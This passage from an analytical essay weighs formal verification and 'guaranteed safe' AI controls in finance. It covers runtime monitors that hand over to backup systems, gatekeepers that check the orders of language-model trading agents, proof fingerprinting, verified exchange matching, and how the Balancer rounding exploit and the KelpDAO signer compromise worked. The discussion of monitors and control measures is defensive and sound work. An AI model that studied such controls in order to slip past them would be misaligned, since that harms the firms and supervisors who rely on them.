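It works less well for a credit model. Suppose a bank has 10,000 loans of $100,000 each and loses 60% of any loan that defaults. The only range certain to be right includes every borrower defaulting, a $600m loss that the bank already knew was possible. Ammann concedes that the approach suits problems that depend on individual people only when their behaviour averages out. If each borrower had an independent 2% chance of default, the bank would lose more than about $15m only once in a thousand years. But a recession affects all borrowers together, so its effect doesn't average out. If it raised everyone's chance of default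 to 6%, the bank would lose about $36m.

Ammann's next safeguard is a monitor that compares events with the world model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system when they differ. The verifier then only has to prove that, a couple of steps ahead, the backup could still return the system to safety. The rule that shrinks a trading position as losses accumulate works similarly.

A monitor can help a trading model when conditions worsen over days or weeks, but it can't sell shares between Friday's close and Monday's open. Monitoring is harder still for credit, because a bank that lends $80m a month may have lent $960m before it has a full year's results for the first month's loans. Switching to a cautious backup model at that point stops new loans but can't undo the loans already made.

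Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for current tools to verify usefully. That is true, but the guaranteed safe approach doesn't require verifying the parameters, because a gatekeeper can check each output instead. This answers the objection well for a trading agent built on a language model, since software can compare every order with a limit. A gatekeeper for a credit model can reject loans above $500,000 or to applicants whose debts exceed five times their income, but it can't determine whether an ordinary $20,000 loan is a mistake.

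Dickson also objects that outsiders can't easily tell whether a proof describes the system they are examining. At Knight Capital, even a perfect proof about the new code wouldn't have applied to the one server that lacked it. Ammann proposes cryptographic checks that tie a proof to a particular system. A trading firm can do much of this easily by calculating a digital fingerprint of the verified program and parameters, and refusing to start any server whose fingerprint doesn't match. A lender that buys a credit model from a secretive vendor might need a zero-knowledge proof, which would let the vendor demonstrate a property of the model without revealing its parameters.

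The timing objection has held up least well. Dickson doubted that AI would help much before it became dangerous itself, though this doubt was mainly about modelling and specification rather than proofs. AI now helps a great deal with proofs. But however much AI improves, it can't supply data on a crisis that hasn't happened, so in finance the objection still applies to modelling and specification, which are the harder part.

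### Verified trading venues

Finance already uses proofs where rules determine the right answer. Passmore and Ignatovich called for more of this work in *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms* (2017), and their company, Aesthetic Integration, built the verification tool Imandra.

They had earlier tried the tool on a dark pool, a private trading venue that hides customers' orders from the public. In January 2015 the Swiss bank UBS paid about $14m to settle SEC charges about its dark pool. Among other things, it had accepted orders priced in fractions of a cent, which let some customers jump the queue by offering a trivially better price. Ignatovich and Passmore (2015), in *Case Study*, turned UBS's public description of the venue into about 800 lines of code and wrote the ban on such prices as a property to prove.

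Imandra found a different fault within two seconds. Under Ignatovich and Passmore's reading of the rules, order 1 ranked above order 2, and order 2 above order 3, but order 1 did not rank above order 3, even though all three had the same effective price. A venue can't sort a queue consistently with such a rule, and traders looking only at completed trades would have trouble noticing the fault. The result is impressive but limited, because Ignatovich and Passmore were promoting their own product and checked a public document that they called ambiguous, not UBS's software.

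Garg and Sarswat (2022), in *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges*, produced something a supervisor could use directly. They studied the continuous auctions in which most exchanges match buyers with sellers, and required three properties:

- Better-priced orders trade first, and earlier orders go first at the same price.
- No two orders left waiting could trade with each other.
- The exchange doesn't lose, invent or alter orders.

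They proved that these properties leave essentially one correct set of trades for any sequence of orders. Suppose two sellers each offer 100 shares at $10, one at 9:00 and the other at 9:01, and a buyer then offers to buy 150 at $10. The first seller must sell 100 and the second 50. If the exchange's records show anything else, the exchange has broken a rule.

They also wrote a matching program, proved that it has all three properties, and used it to look for errors in real exchange data. This check needs only the exchange's records of orders and trades, not its code. The version in *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions* (Garg and Sarswat, 2024) matches ten million orders in a couple of minutes, while their first version needed a few days. While building the faster version, they found serious gaps in the specification of a standard component in their proof software, which shows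 that even specialists' specifications need checking. *Double Auctions* (2024) applies a similar method to auctions that collect orders for a while and then match them all at once.

Verifying the checks on an AI agent's orders is a newer idea. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) proposes using Lean 4 to block any action by a financial agent unless the action is proved compliant. It cites Amazon's Cedar, a language for writing access rules. Cedar's developers proved that a rule forbidding access always overrides one permitting it.

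Someone still has to translate the firm's written policy into code. *Agentic Trading* (2026) notes that some prototypes use a language model for this, which introduces randomness into a control that should behave the same way every time. If a policy caps any one stock at 10% of the portfolio and the translation leaves out options, the software can prove that every order complies with the coded rule while the firm's real exposure to a stock is 20%.

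All this work concerns rules and records. None of these proofs shows that a trading strategy or a credit model will avoid large losses.

### Verified code that still lost money

Smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer digital assets on a blockchain, are a harsher test because anyone can attack them and a mistake can cost millions within minutes.

On 3 November 2025, attackers drained $128.64m from Balancer, an exchange built from such contracts, in under half an hour, according to *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025). BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the total at more than $125m, including losses at projects that had copied the code, and reports that about $45m was later recovered.

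Balancer's users deposit assets in pools and receive pool tokens that represent their shares. When a trader asked for an exact amount of one asset, the contract rounded that amount down before it calculated the payment, so it charged too little. Rounding 1,000,000.9 units down to 1,000,000 loses the pool almost nothing, but rounding 9.9 units down to 9 undercharges the trader by about 9%. The attackers first removed nearly all of a pool's assets, which made the rounding errors large, and then traded back and forth.

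The verification firm Certora had examined these pools in 2022. In Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), it lists what it had proved: users' pool tokens never add up to more than the recorded total, and nobody can create new ones without adding assets. Neither property rules out the attack. Certora names two that would have caught it:

- Swapping one asset for another and back never leaves a trader with more than before.
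- No user's action ever reduces the value of a pool token.

Certora had also simplified the pool's arithmetic to make the proofs manageable, and it acknowledges that this can hide small rounding errors. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) explains that the security firm's reviewers reported a rounding problem in related pools in 2021 but couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit it. In 2022 they reviewed the type of pool that attackers later drained, but the faulty maths library was outside the scope of their work. Trail of Bits now recommends secondary controls, such as limits on how fast assets can leave. These hard limits would have reduced the loss even if nobody had known about the rounding error.

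Balancer's specification was incomplete, whereas KelpDAO's contract relied on a false assumption about the outside world. It released assets when a message from another blockchain arrived with one outside signer's approval, on the assumption that approved messages were genuine. In April 2026 an attacker compromised the signer and KelpDAO lost $292m, even though the contract worked as its designers intended. A proof that it released assets only with the signer's approval would have remained true throughout the theft.

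Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) argues that a formal model of the whole system would have forced the designers to list the signer and ask what would happen if it failed. The company sells such models, and the missing component is easier to name after a theft, but the advice is sound and applies equally to a trading firm that relies on one price feed.

### What a supervisor could accept

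Under present rules, a supervisor can treat a proof in a bank's validation file as one more piece of evidence. A proof that the checking code never passes an oversized order could help a broker show that its order controls are reasonably designed, as the US Market Access Rule requires. The broker would still have to show that every order goes through the code, which is where Knight failed. A supervisor with access to an exchange's records could also run a verified checker on them itself.

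Proofs are most useful for properties that a simple check on a model's output can't enforce. A verifier may take hours to prove that a network never takes a position above $60m, but a few lines of code outside the network can enforce the same limit. No such check can ensure that a credit score never falls as income rises, because that requires comparing applicants, including hypothetical ones. It therefore makes sense to verify the limit-checking code around a trading model and the decision rules inside a credit model.

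The company Aesthetic Integration complains that financial regulators demand "sufficient testing" without defining it, while aviation regulators set precise requirements for critical software. The complaint is fair, although the company would profit from stricter standards. A supervisor could publish a short list of properties that order controls must have, such as counting split orders together and including options in position limits, and let firms demonstrate them by either proof or extensive testing.

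Other uses would need new rules. For example, a bank could get a lower capital requirement for a proof only if the capital rules recognised it. Such a rule could multiply the proven maximum position by a market move that the supervisor chooses, and then by a margin for error. With a 20% move and a 1.5 multiplier, reducing the maximum position from $100m to $60m would cut the requirement from $30m to $18m. The bank should get the same reduction for a reliable hard limit of $60m, because that would cap the position just as well.

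A rule on retraining might do more good. Basel requires a supervisor to approve each significant change to a bank's capital model. The supervisor could instead approve a range of changes in advance, provided each version passes the same proofs and tests before use. It would have to decide which proof checkers it trusts and how a bank shows that it is running the verified version. A new version could pass every proof and still forecast badly, so the bank would still need backtests and capital.

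A law like Tegmark's would go furthest, by forbidding firms to use a model without a quantitative bound. Firms could already comply for a position limit, but for losses the law would have to state which market moves and default rates the bound must cover. Whoever wrote that list would be making many of the decisions involved in setting capital requirements.
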